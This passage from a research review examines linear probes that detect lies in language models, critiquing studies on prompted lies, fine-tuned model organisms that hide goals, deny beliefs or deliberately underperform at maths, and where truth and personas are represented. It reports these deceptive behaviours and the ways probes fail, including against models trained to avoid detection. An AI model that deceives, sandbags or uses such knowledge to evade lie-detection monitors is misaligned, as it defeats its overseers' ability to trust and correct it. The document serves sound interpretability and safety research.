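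Kumar then trained probes on plain answers plus four of the styles. On the four styles left out of training, the average rose from 0.921 to 0.983 at 27B and from 0.916 to 0.979 at 4B. Kumar concludes that the larger models' fragility came from narrow training data. But in that experiment the probes trained on plain answers already did equally well at both sizes, so the varied training data cannot have removed the difference between the sizes.

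Adding styles to the training data still seems worthwhile. Most of the gain came from Shakespearean and sarcastic answers, because the probes already scored at least 0.98 on the other two unseen styles. Sarcasm remained the hardest style, at 0.932 for the 27B model, perhaps because an honest sarcastic answer can be literally false. The new training examples still contained instructions to lie or be honest, so the improved probe may only be better at detecting those instructions across styles.

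Retraining the probe for each prompt or style makes comparisons between them harder to interpret. *The Truth Was Never Gone* reports a test of 14 rewordings of a system prompt on one Llama model. Probes retrained for each wording had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 in the rival cases, while a single fixed probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. On the wording where the retrained probe scored 0.080, the fixed probe scored 0.986, although both were perfectly accurate on held-out ally cases. The retrained scores alone would have suggested that some prompts made the model hide the truth. A fixed probe can also fail on a new task, so it is best to report results from both kinds of probe.

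### Two fine-tuned models

Some researchers avoid instructions by fine-tuning one copy of a model to answer correctly and another to answer incorrectly. The label then always matches the copy that produced the activations. Zolfaghari (2026) used this design in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, with five models of 1.4 to 9 billion parameters and questions from TruthfulQA. In four of the models, a linear probe separated the two copies perfectly within the first three layers.

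Zolfaghari does not claim that the second copy lies, since it may have no correct belief to contradict. A control in the paper also casts doubt on the whole design. Zolfaghari fine-tuned two more copies of each model on random subsets of data unrelated to honesty, and a probe could tell these apart too, with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer. Fine-tuning therefore leaves a trace that a probe can detect before the model has done much processing, and a researcher running a layer sweep could mistake it for an early representation of honesty.

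When a single original model, without fine-tuning, read both sets of answers, the best probes reached AUROCs of only 0.72 to 0.84. The identity of the copy could therefore account for all of the rise to 1.

Zolfaghari argues that the fingerprint is largely separate from the honesty signal because the two directions barely overlap, with an average absolute cosine of 0.016 to 0.048. But the overlap could also be this low if both directions were only fingerprints. If each round of fine-tuning moved a copy's activations in its own random direction, the direction between the two control copies would be almost perpendicular to the direction between the honest and dishonest copies, even if neither had anything to do with honesty. Removing the control direction raised the honesty probe's log loss by 4% to 23%, but this removes the fingerprint of the control copies, not that of the honest and dishonest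 copies.

Good results on new questions don't resolve the problem either, because the same two copies of the model answer them. The probes scored at least 0.993 on questions from another benchmark, MMLU, in four of the five models. On paraphrased TruthfulQA questions, they scored only 0.52 to 0.59. Zolfaghari concludes that the direction depends on the wording of the questions, but this is hard to reconcile with the MMLU result, where the wording changed much more. Zolfaghari notes that the copies used in the paraphrase test may have had different fine-tuning settings from the main ones. If the probe was trained on the original pair, it may have failed because it had learned to recognise those two copies.

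There are two better tests. One is to run true and false answers through both copies, then measure the probe's AUROC within each copy. A probe that only identifies the copy would score 0.5. The other is to fine-tune several honest and several dishonest copies, train the probe on some of them, and test it on the rest.

Identical activations in the training and test data can also inflate scores. Zolfaghari first obtained suspiciously high control scores for this reason, and the duplicates probably came from short or formulaic responses. Grouping the duplicates fixed the problem, and the fingerprint remained.

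Training and testing a probe within a single model avoids the fingerprint. Hollinsworth et al. and Cooney et al. do this for models trained to hide a goal, fitting a separate probe for each model. In Hollinsworth et al.'s comparison, the lies are about the goal, while the honest answers respond to control questions. A probe could therefore still distinguish them by topic, so this comparison also needs a text baseline.

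### The checks in order

The steps below first check for problems that would make later results meaningless. Steps 3 to 7 are worth running at every layer still under consideration, because layers that score equally well on ordinary data may score differently on these tests.

1. List everything that differs between the lies and the honest answers, including the model, system prompt, topic, length and style. Keep paired answers and duplicates on the same side of the split.
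2. Take both classes from the same model. If that is impossible, test the probe within each model and on models left out of training.
3. Train text classifiers on the response alone and on the whole transcript. If either matches the probe, look for the cue it uses before crediting the activations.
4. Insert the same neutral response after honest and deceptive instructions. An AUROC well above 0.5 means the probe can read the instruction without any lie.
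5. Rank lies against correct answers given under the same instruction to lie. If the probe cannot separate them, it may still detect deceptive instructions, but it does not detect lies.
6. Test true answers that disobey the system prompt against false ones that obey it. If the probe prefers the false answers, add examples like these to the training data and use new ones for the next test.
7. Test several styles that were not in the training data, using the same responses at every layer. Choose the layer on some of the styles and report the result on the others.
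8. Fix the probe, layer and threshold before testing on new kinds of lie.

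## Testing the choice on kinds of lie the probe has not seen

A probe can pass all of these checks and still fail on a kind of lie that was not in its training data. So far, neither trying another layer nor using a more flexible probe has reliably fixed this problem for probes on a single layer. Often the new lies are easy to separate from honest answers at the same layer, but along a different direction from the one the probe learned.

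### Moving the probe to another layer

Kumar trained a probe on each of the three datasets described earlier (factual questions, role-play and belief contradictions) and tested it on the other two. Each probe read the layer that worked best for its own dataset, the source. A poor score on another dataset, the target, might therefore only mean that the target needed a different layer. Kumar checked this on the 12B and 27B models in three steps:

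1. Test the source probe at the source's best layer.
2. Apply the same weights to activations from the target's best layer.
3. Train a new probe on the source data at the target's best layer, and test it on the target.

The table gives the average AUROCs that Kumar reports. The middle row follows from the reported changes between steps.

| Step | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Source probe at the source's best layer | 0.711 | 0.602 |
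| Same weights at the target's best layer | 0.622 | 0.441 |
| Retrained at the target's best layer | 0.663 | 0.574 |

Moving the weights to another layer without retraining lowers the score, since weights fitted to one layer may not suit another. Retraining recovers only part of the loss, leaving an overall change of −0.048 for the 12B model and −0.028 for the 27B model. Kumar therefore concludes that the choice of layer does not explain the poor transfer.

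There is a problem with the starting figures. The first step is meant to repeat Kumar's main transfer experiment, which gave these scores:

| Trained on | Tested on | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | Role-play | 0.443 | 0.460 |
| Factual questions | Belief contradictions | 0.753 | 0.147 |
| Role-play | Factual questions | 0.859 | 0.774 |
| Role-play | Belief contradictions | 0.433 | 0.222 |
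| Belief contradictions | Factual questions | 0.442 | 0.402 |
| Belief contradictions | Role-play | 0.520 | 0.502 |
| Average | | 0.575 | 0.418 |

These averages are far below 0.711 and 0.602, and Kumar does not explain the difference. Adding the three scores of probes tested on their own dataset would raise the averages to 0.716 and 0.612, so Kumar may have included those scores by mistake. It is therefore unclear whether changing the layer hurt or helped transfer. If the same mistake affects every step, the change did hurt transfer, by about 0.07 and 0.04, but if only the starting figures are wrong, it helped by 0.088 and 0.156. Either way, the retrained probes average no more than 0.663, while probes tested on their own dataset score about 0.999.

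Kumar attributes the failure to "geometric disjointness", the idea that different kinds of deception occupy separate regions of the activation space. Unrelated directions should give AUROCs near 0.5, as in the last pair of datasets. But the 27B probe trained on factual questions scored 0.147 on belief contradictions, far below chance, so the two directions must be related, with opposite signs, much like the reversed rankings in *Beyond Liars' Bench*. In one case, changing the layer strengthened a reversal. Retraining the 27B belief-contradiction probe at the best layer for factual questions lowered its score on those questions from 0.402 to 0.298.

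The table also gives little support to Kumar's claim that kinds of deception grow further apart in larger models. The average transfer score rose from 0.53 at 1B to 0.55 at 4B and 0.58 at 12B, then fell to 0.42 at 27B.

Kumar's test may also have used the wrong layers. The target's best layer is the one where a probe trained on the target scores highest, but on the factual questions almost every layer scores close to 1, so no layer clearly stands out. Even if one did, it might not be the best layer for transfer. Moustafa and colleagues found that a deeper layer could be better for a probe trained on the test set but worse for one trained on other lies.

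A more direct test would be to train the source probe at every layer, pick the layer that scores best on half of the target data, and report its score on the other half. This would measure how much a better layer could help, but it needs labelled examples of the target lies, so it could not be used to pick a layer for a new kind of lie that has none. Kumar's experiment does not show whether extra capacity improves transfer, because it tested the MLP probe only on the dataset it was trained on.

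### The training prompts matter more than the layer

As noted earlier, the instruction pair explained most of the variance in AUROC among the probes in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. The researchers trained linear probes on Gemma 2 9B, each on simple statements that follow either an honest or a dishonest instruction. They varied the layer, the pair of instructions, the set of statements and the tokens the probe read, and measured how much of the variance each choice explained. They then repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B.

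| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Remainder | 23.6% | 18.4% |

These shares depend on which options the researchers tried. On Gemma, which has 42 layers, they compared only layers 20, 25 and 31, roughly 50% to 75% of the way through the model. The 57 new instruction pairs they wrote varied far more than these layers did. If they had included layer 2, where a probe might do little better than chance, the layer's share would probably have been larger.

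The layer can also matter for a given probe even when it explains only a small share of the variance. Suppose one instruction pair gives AUROCs of 0.8 at layer 20 and 0.6 at layer 31, while another gives 0.6 and 0.8. Both layers average 0.7, so the layer explains none of the variance, even though choosing the wrong one lowers either probe's AUROC by 0.2. The remainder includes effects like this, where the best layer depends on the training data.

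The study's other results are stronger evidence that layer and capacity were not what limited transfer. The researchers fixed the layer at 20 and tested linear probes on ten deception datasets:

| Training data for the probe | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Standard instruction pair | 0.689 on average |
| Pair chosen on separate validation data | 0.721 on average |
| Best pair for each test dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 on average |
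| 80% of the test dataset itself | at least 0.993 on nine of the ten |

A linear probe at layer 20 could therefore separate the classes almost perfectly in nine of the datasets when it was trained on examples from the same dataset. These scores may partly reflect cues specific to each dataset, but another layer or an MLP could improve on them only slightly. Most of the shortfall came from training the probe on the wrong contrast.

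The 0.797 is too high because the researchers picked the best of many probes using the same data they report results on. When they picked the best of 16 probes on half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. They also generated test sets for 16 kinds of deception, such as evasion and forgery. The probe whose instructions matched the kind of deception beat the standard probe on 12 of the 16, but ranked among the top three on only eight.

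Training on more varied instructions does not reliably improve the probe either. Cooney and colleagues retrained the standard probe on the study's more varied data and tested it on prompted lies from 31 models. The median balanced accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Accuracy rose from 0.84 to 0.92 on Qwen 3.6 27B but fell from 0.95 to 0.82 on the closely related Qwen 3.5 27B.

### How less capacity can improve transfer

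Restricting a probe's input may help more than making the probe more flexible. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, presented at ICML 2026, tests linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B with three deception datasets not used in training. The researchers projected the activations onto a small subset of the training data's principal components before fitting the probe. With a suitable subset, the probes did almost as well on new datasets as probes trained directly on them.

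A toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose two numbers in the activation matter, and let y be +1 for a lie and −1 for an honest answer. The first number contains a lie signal equal to y. The second contains a cue, such as a trace of the instruction to lie, which equals 2y in the training data. Both contain independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. Logistic regression weights the two numbers in the ratio 1 to 2 because the cue is more reliable in training. The table shows the AUROC of that probe and of two probes that each use only one of the numbers. In the last column, the cue equals −y.

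| Probe reads | Training data | New lies, no cue | New lies, cue reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both numbers | 0.999 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Lie signal only | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Cue only | 0.998 | 0.50 | 0.08 |

The probe that reads only the lie signal is worse on the training data but much better on new lies, because it cannot use the cue. An MLP could not learn from the training data that the cue will stop working. A stronger weight penalty would not help either, because the difference between the average lie and the average honest answer has the same ratio of 1 to 2.

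A restricted probe transfers well only if it keeps the right components. In the example, validation on data like the training data would favour the cue over the lie signal (0.998 against 0.92). PCA can also mix the two in one component because they rise and fall together in the training data. Keeping the components with the most variance, as Kumar did, therefore does not guarantee better transfer.

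In the Llama study, a language model helped choose components by their meaning. It looked at the examples that scored highest and lowest on each component and judged whether the contrast seemed to be a form of deception that would carry over to other settings. Probes on the top-rated components closed 78% of the gap between an ordinary probe and the best achievable one on a dataset of insider-trading reports, but only 25% on a dataset of deliberate underperformance. If the ordinary probe scored 0.60 and the best achievable one 0.90 on both datasets, these probes would score 0.83 and 0.68.

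According to the study, the directions the original probes weighted heavily seemed to encode surface features of the training data, while the directions that transferred encoded the same contrast more abstractly. This is promising for researchers who have only a few kinds of labelled lie, but the results come from one fairly small model.

### From prompted lies to trained lies

All the lies so far in this section came from models that were prompted to deceive or put under pressure to do so. Cooney and colleagues tested whether detectors that work on prompted lies also work on models trained to lie. They compared four:

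- the instruction-pair probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues
- their own follow-up probe
- a classifier that asks 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and uses the probabilities the model gives to each answer
- a language model that reads the transcript, including the model's written reasoning

On prompted lies about trivia, all four tended to do better on more capable models. Across the 31 models, which had 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, the rank correlation between balanced accuracy and a general capability index was between 0.41 and 0.71. There were large exceptions. For example, the follow-up probe scored 0.93 on GLM-4.7 but only 0.73 on Kimi K2.6, which ranks higher on the index.

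To study trained lies, Cooney and colleagues built 13 model organisms from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Model organisms are models trained to have a known hidden behaviour. The researchers described each behaviour in a system prompt, recorded the model's responses and had another model lightly edit them. They then fine-tuned the original model on the edited responses without the prompt. One organism believes that the user is a woman. It uses the feminine form of the verb when asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, but it denies knowing the user's gender when asked directly.

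The researchers kept only responses in which the written reasoning showed the hidden belief. They also tested some organisms on tasks unlike the training data. The gender organisms acted on their belief in 60% of cases on Qwen 3.5 and 78% on Qwen 3.6. The organisms trained to underperform at maths reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions.

The three detectors that do not read the reasoning did much worse on these organisms than on prompted lies from the original models. The table gives medians.

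| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted → trained | AUROC, prompted → trained |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair probe | 0.85 → 0.52 | 0.91 → 0.75 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.81 → 0.65 | 0.87 → 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.93 → 0.62 |

The language model that reads the reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but it had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues selected responses whose reasoning revealed the belief.

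Part of the drop comes from the poorly placed threshold mentioned earlier. If the scores of lies and honest answers followed normal curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.75 would allow a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 with the best threshold. The follow-up probe is close to that. For the instruction-pair probe, the threshold would account for roughly half of the fall from 0.85 to 0.52, and worse ranking would account for the rest.

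To find out whether fine-tuning caused the drop, Cooney and colleagues gave the original Qwen 3.5 27B the system prompt for the gender secret without fine-tuning it. The instruction-pair probe still failed, with a balanced accuracy of 0.50 and an AUROC of 0.68, so it has trouble with this kind of lie even when the lie is prompted. The follow-up probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 and an AUROC of at least 0.90, so its weakness on the trained gender organisms probably comes from the fine-tuning, although the comparison covers only one kind of secret.

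Cooney and colleagues fitted new probe weights for every organism, but they used prompted lies to choose the layer and the type of probe, which ranged from difference of means to MLP. The experiment therefore does not show whether another layer would have worked better on trained lies.

In a side experiment, Cooney and colleagues gave the unrelated-questions detector a richer input and a more flexible classifier, replacing its 50 answer probabilities with activations from 80% of the way through the model and using an MLP. Median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.81 to 0.76. The detector had learned from lies about science questions under other prompts, so this is a mild case of extra capacity hurting transfer, though a different layer might have done better.

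Success on ordinary data, whether prompted or trained, does not establish that a probe would be reliable against a model trained to avoid detection.

### Introspective falsehoods with wider probes

Hollinsworth and colleagues reported much better results a few months later. They trained their four probe designs on contextual falsehoods and tested them on three kinds of introspective falsehood, where the transcript alone does not show what the model believes.

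One test used multiple-choice questions that a model had answered the same way ten times out of ten. The researchers added a hint that pushed the model towards another answer, then asked whether it would have given the same answer without the hint. The two probes that read whole exchanges consistently beat the two that read only the last token, which is evidence that a wider span or extra capacity helped. Each prompt had both an honest and a deceptive answer, so a probe could not succeed by reading the prompt alone, but it could have succeeded by detecting whether the answer matched the hint.

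In another test, models developed in China answered 90 politically sensitive questions. The simplest probe design was enough here, since all four probes had AUROCs of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. But the researchers used only answers that a separate language model had rated as clearly deceptive or clearly truthful, so borderline cases could not lower the scores.

The third test used seven of Cooney and colleagues' organisms and a new one, all based on Qwen 3.6 27B. The researchers asked each organism whether it had a particular hidden goal. A denial was a lie if the organism had that goal and honest if it did not. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight. It was 0.81 and 0.83 on the two gender organisms, and 0.63 on the one that underperforms at maths.

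The new organism provides a control for topic because it promotes a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs, only when the system prompt says that the user is an enterprise customer. For enterprise users, the probe separated its false denials from honest denials of other goals with an AUROC of 0.997. For free users, the organism behaves normally, so the same denial counts as honest. The AUROC for these denials was 0.75, and the probe flagged only 2% of them at a 2% false-positive rate. Topic may explain the 0.75, but since the denial is the same for both groups, it cannot explain the near-perfect score for enterprise users.

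Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the maths organism scores poorly because it does not believe it has the hidden goal when asked about it. As evidence, they show that the AUROC rises to 0.93 once the transcript contains an example of the behaviour. However, such an example can turn the denial into a contextual falsehood, which is what the probe was trained to detect, so the rise is also consistent with a probe that missed the belief.

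### Why the results on trained lies differ

The two studies differ in several ways. The table compares Cooney and colleagues' follow-up probe with the axial probe, a small transformer that Hollinsworth and colleagues used on the organisms.

| | Cooney and colleagues | Hollinsworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main metric | Balanced accuracy at a preset threshold | AUROC |
| Training data | Prompted lies about which country a city is in | 152,980 transcripts from 28 families |
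| Input | One layer, at the model's own yes or no | Six layers, all tokens of the last exchange |
| Score | One reply | Difference between two inserted replies |
| Organisms | 13, on Qwen 3.5 and Qwen 3.6 | 8, on Qwen 3.6 only |
| Selection of responses | Reasoning must show the hidden belief | A monitor of the reasoning must flag the lies and pass the honest denials |

A good part of the disagreement comes from comparing different metrics. The follow-up probe's 0.65 is a balanced accuracy, while the axial probe's 0.908 is a median AUROC. The follow-up probe's median AUROC was 0.75, so the gap on the same metric is about 0.16.

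More data and a wider, six-layer probe may not explain the rest of the improvement over Cooney and colleagues, because a simple baseline did just as well without either. Hollinsworth and colleagues also asked the organism "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities it gave to an admission and a denial. This method uses no probe and no training data, and its median AUROC was 0.913, slightly higher than the axial probe's. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the choice of organisms, the selection of responses or the comparison of two fixed replies.

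The baseline also limits what the organism results show about probes. If the model's own answer probabilities reveal the lie equally well, an auditor could use those instead of training a probe. Running both studies' probes and this baseline on the same responses would show how much the extra data and capacity contribute. A layer sweep on the organisms would show whether a single-layer probe fails on trained lies at every depth or only at the depth chosen for prompted lies.

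## Where honesty-relevant information is represented

Whether one layer can be used to detect both prompted and trained lies depends on what the model represents at each depth. "Honesty" covers at least four variables, which may be represented in different places: whether a statement is true, whether the model or the character it is playing treats it as true, whether the model is set to lie, and what it is about to say.

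Suppose a user asks whether the Sun circles the Earth. The model replies either as an ordinary assistant or as a scholar living in 1500, and the system prompt tells it to be honest or to lie.

| Speaker and instruction | Claim is true | Speaker holds it true | Set to lie | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant, honest | no | no | no | no |
| Assistant, lying | no | no | yes | yes |
| Scholar, honest | no | yes | no | yes |
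| Scholar, lying | no | yes | yes | no |

A probe for the instruction and a probe for the answer would get identical scores if the data included only the first two rows. Across all four rows, neither the instruction nor the speaker's belief predicts the answer on its own, so a researcher can look for each variable separately. Adding true claims would vary the first column too.

### Readable and used

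A variable is readable at a layer if a probe can predict it from the activations there. The model uses it if changing it changes what the model does. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, point out that a probe's success or failure does not show whether the model uses the feature.

Researchers test for use by intervening on the activations. One method is ablation, which removes a direction:

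1. Train a probe at one layer and take its direction w.
2. Run the model on test questions and record its answers.
3. Run it again, but set every activation's component along w to the average value, so that it no longer varies with the variable. The later layers process the altered activations as usual.
4. Compare the answers. Repeat with an unrelated direction along which the activations vary about as much, to see what any removal of that size would do.

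The other method, activation patching, copies activations from one run into another:

1. Write two prompts that differ in one respect, such as an instruction to be honest or to lie.
2. Run the honest prompt and save its activations.
3. Run the lying prompt, but replace the activation at one layer and token with the saved one.
4. Measure how far the answer moves towards the honest one.
5. Repeat for every layer and token.

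For example, the score might be the model's preference for the true answer over the false one. If it is +4 in the honest run, −2 in the lying run and +2.5 after patching, the patch has restored (2.5 + 2)/(4 + 2), or 75%, of the difference.

Where a patch works depends on which tokens carry the relevant information at that layer. Patching the instruction tokens works in early layers but stops working once later tokens carry the information from the instruction. Patching the last token works only after the information reaches it. At the last layer, patching the last token always restores 100% of the answer because the model computes its answer from that activation alone, so success there is not evidence of anything specific to lying.

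Both methods can give misleading results. If the model keeps two copies of a variable, removing one may change nothing. A large edit can also produce activations that never occur normally, and the model may then behave strangely for reasons unrelated to the variable.

### Whether a statement is true

Marks and Tegmark used patching in 2023 to find where Llama 2 13B evaluates whether a statement is true. They gave the model a few statements labelled true or false, followed by a new one to label, and patched activations between versions of the prompt that named different cities. Three groups of activations affected the model's answer. The first was over the city's name and seemed to hold the city's identity. The second was around the full stop at the end of the new statement. The third was over the last token of the prompt, in later layers, and held the label the model was about to give.

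They then added truth directions to the middle group, at the end of the statement, and could make the model label false statements as true and true ones as false. Directions from the difference of class means had more effect than those from logistic regression, although both kinds of probe classified statements well. A direction's classification accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much the model uses it.

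This experiment separates a statement's truth from the model's next word by token position as well as by layer depth, but it does not separate truth from belief, because the statements were simple facts that the model knew. Adding a direction to the model's activations shows only that the direction can change the answer. Testing whether the model normally depends on that direction requires ablating it.

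A model may use different processes to recall a fact and to judge a statement about it. The Decoder's article *AI models don't have a unified "self" - and that's not a bug* describes an Anthropic finding that Claude uses one mechanism to recall that bananas are yellow and another, unconnected one to confirm that the statement "Bananas are yellow" is true. A probe trained on true and false statements might then detect the second mechanism, while a lie told in answer to an open question might mostly involve the first.

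### When the probe and the answer disagree

When a probe gives the right answer and the model gives the wrong one, the model is not necessarily lying. Liu and colleagues tested the lying explanation on two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, by comparing each model's preferred answer with the output of a linear probe trained on labelled question-answer pairs. In one example, GPT gave "yes" a probability of 0.70 when asked whether Sting is a police officer, while the probe gave a probability of 0.9 that "yes" was incorrect.

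The table gives the accuracies for GPT-J. The last row averages the two methods with a weight chosen on separate data.

| Method | Yes-no questions (BoolQ) | Science exams (SciQ) | Factual claims (CREAK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own answer | 61.8% | 84.1% | 50.4% |
| Probe | 62.5% | 88.6% | 71.0% |
| Both combined | 62.7% | 90.5% | 71.3% |

Most disagreements between the probe and the model occurred when at least one had low confidence. Cases where the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong were common only on CREAK, where the probe also made many errors. On the other two datasets, the model was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the opposite. The probe's main advantage was better calibration, meaning its confidence more closely matched how often it was right.

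The probes were also trained on thousands of labelled examples, while the models answered without any. After Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on the same kind of data, its answers were more accurate than those of a probe on the original model, by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK. So part of what looked like hidden knowledge came from training the probes on the task.

The main probes read the last layer, and other layers gave about the same accuracy. These models are small and old, and nobody had trained or told them to lie, so the experiment gives little evidence about where a lie is represented. It does show that researchers need to rule out another explanation before they attribute a gap between the probe's output and the model's answer to deception.

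### A right answer behind a trained wrong one

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly otherwise. They could then train a probe only on the contexts with correct answers and test it where the model's output was wrong.

Linear probes usually still gave the right answer, especially in the middle layers. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between the truthful and untruthful contexts. For example, if the AUROC were 1.0 in the truthful context and 0.2 in the untruthful one, the probe would reach 0.91. On questions harder than those in its training data, the same method recovered 75% of the gap.

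In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, a probe trained only on ally cases read the secret bit correctly at earlier layers but backwards at the last layer, probably because the last layer mostly holds what the model is about to say.

In both studies, the model still represented the right answer partway through its computation before giving the wrong one. Neither study shows that this happens with every falsehood a model is trained to tell. Cooney and colleagues found that many existing model organisms do not verifiably believe the opposite of what they say, so those models may have no layer that represents a hidden truth.

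### The instruction to lie

*Localizing Lying in Llama* (Campbell, Ren and Guo, 2023) is the best-known attempt to find which parts of a model matter for instructed lies. The researchers told Llama 2 70B to lie about whether statements were true, then used probes and patching to narrow the lying down to layers 19 to 23 of 80, or 24% to 29% depth. Replacing the outputs of 46 attention heads in these layers with those from an honest run was enough to make the model answer honestly. That is under 1% of the model's 5,120 heads.

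This is evidence that the model uses the information, and that it switches from honest to dishonest answers in fairly early layers. The well-known probe on layer 22 of Llama 3.3 70B reads from almost the same depth, though in a later model. But the experiment used explicit instructions and one-word answers. The heads may carry the instruction to the position where the model answers. If so, they would do the same for any instruction that reverses an answer, such as "reply with the opposite". They might not be involved at all when the model lies without being instructed to.

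Probes can detect an instruction in many more layers than those that use it. Kumar's probes on the Gemma 3 models, which seem to have detected the instruction, were nearly perfect at most depths. The later layers may carry the instruction without using it.

### What a persona holds true

A model playing Aristotle will assert that the Sun circles the Earth. *When Roleplaying, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) uses truth probes to test whether the role also changes what the model represents as true, or only its output. The paper mainly compares false statements that people of the persona's era believed with false statements on the same topics that they did not believe, where "false" means false today. A probe that follows the persona should score the believed statements higher, while a probe for present-day truth should score both kinds alike.

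Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, adds a test of whether models use the information that truth probes detect. Ghosh asked models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families to play a European scholar living in 1500. The truth probes shifted towards "true" on falsehoods that people believed in 1500, and the models called 41% to 89% of those falsehoods true, compared with 3% to 6% without the persona.

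Removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect on the answers by only 0–13%. For example, if the persona raised the share of period falsehoods called true from 5% to 65%, cutting that effect by 13% would still leave the share at about 57%. Ghosh also tried a truth probe at the position of the generated answer. Its scores correlated with the answer at 0.82 to 0.94, but it accounted for only 1–18% of the effect. The results were similar when the models wrote full sentences, and with LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning.

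Ghosh concludes that some other feature, which the persona produces and which is present at the answer position, is responsible. A small calculation shows how this could happen. Let t be the position along the truth direction and p another feature, both −1 without the persona and +1 with it, and let the model call a claim true when

0.1t + 0.9p > 0

A probe for t predicts the answer perfectly, but removing t from both runs only shrinks the scores from ±1 to ±0.9 and changes no answers.

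The same numbers could also arise if the model stored its judgement of truth along ten directions that each contributed a tenth of the score. Removing the one direction the probe found would again reduce the score by 10%, even though truth determined the answer completely. The counts of removable directions showed that one probe direction rarely captures everything a linear probe can read. Ghosh removed more than one direction, which makes this explanation less likely but does not exclude it. A stricter test would keep removing directions until no new linear probe could read the persona's view, and only then examine the answers.

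Ghosh has doubts about the same step. Ghosh is "fairly confident" that the effect holds across at least four model families but less certain about the mechanism, and has results only for linear probes. If the models combine belief and role nonlinearly, removing linear directions could miss that combination.

Marks and Tegmark showed that adding a truth direction can change a model's answer, while Ghosh found that removing truth directions had little effect on the persona's answers. These findings are compatible because the model may have more than one way to produce an answer.

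*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* extracts directions for traits such as assertiveness under different personas, and finds that a trait's direction varies with the active persona. Probes built on the default assistant may therefore become less accurate as the model moves away from that persona. If the truth direction also varies by persona, a researcher who removes the assistant's truth direction while the model is playing a scholar from the year 1500 may be removing the wrong one.

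Behaviour also shows that a persona's beliefs can differ from the model's. According to *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?*, fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on documents claiming that "Qwen3 believes X, even though X is false" makes it act as if it believes X when the system prompt calls it Qwen3, but not otherwise. The effect was smaller for beliefs that would harm the user. The same denial from such a model could therefore be honest or a lie, depending on the name in the system prompt. None of these persona studies identifies the layer depth at which the persona's beliefs are represented.

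### What the model could put into words

The clearest evidence on depth comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), although the paper is not about lying. Gurnee and colleagues looked for concepts that a model is in a position to mention, whether or not it does. Most of the results are for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Their method, the Jacobian lens, asks how a small change to an activation at layer l would change the final layer at that token and later ones. Averaging this over many positions in 1,000 prompts gives a matrix Jₗ for each layer. The lens then computes

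softmax(W · norm(Jₗhₗ))

where W is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its last activation into word scores. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model say at some point. Because of the averaging, the list reflects a general tendency and not just the next word.

The lens readouts are mostly noise up to about 38% of the model's depth. From about 38% to 92%, they show abstract concepts that persist over many tokens, and in the last layers they show the next word. When the model copied a sentence while silently working out 3² − 2, the lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven" at successive depths, and finally the next piece of the sentence.

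The noise in the early layers could be a fault of the lens, so Gurnee and colleagues ran another test without it. They replaced a country's name in a sentence with a blend of two countries' embeddings and varied the proportions. In early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the blend. From about 38% depth, it jumped to one country or the other. This supports the boundary, though only for one kind of ambiguity. The boundary's location could be off by a few percentage points because the researchers sampled 25 layers.

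They also tested whether the model uses these representations. In one experiment, the model was asked to think of a sport and then name it, and replacing the "soccer" component of its activations with an equal amount of "rugby" made it name rugby. In a larger test, they split each concept's direction into a part made of a few lens vectors and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

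A probe does not distinguish between the parts. It could detect a concept almost perfectly from the remainder, which has far more variance, and so find a direction that hardly affects what the model reports. Splitting a lie probe's direction in the same way and ablating each part would show whether the probe had found a direction of this kind.

Some of the readouts relate directly to honesty. The word "secretly" appeared in a model trained to write malicious code, and "fictional" appeared when Claude played a character other than itself. The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable* also reports "deliberately" and "fraud" during ordinary coding tasks in which the model's visible behaviour looked normal. These words show that something related to deception was readable, but a word like "fraud" does not show whether the model was planning fraud, had noticed it or was thinking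 about the topic.

An intervention on honesty itself gives stronger evidence. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect, but did not train its behaviour on the tasks. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" then appeared in the readouts during those tasks, and the model behaved better. The Decoder reports that deception attempts fell from 0.38 to 0.05 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Removing the new representations largely undid the improvement, so the model was using them.

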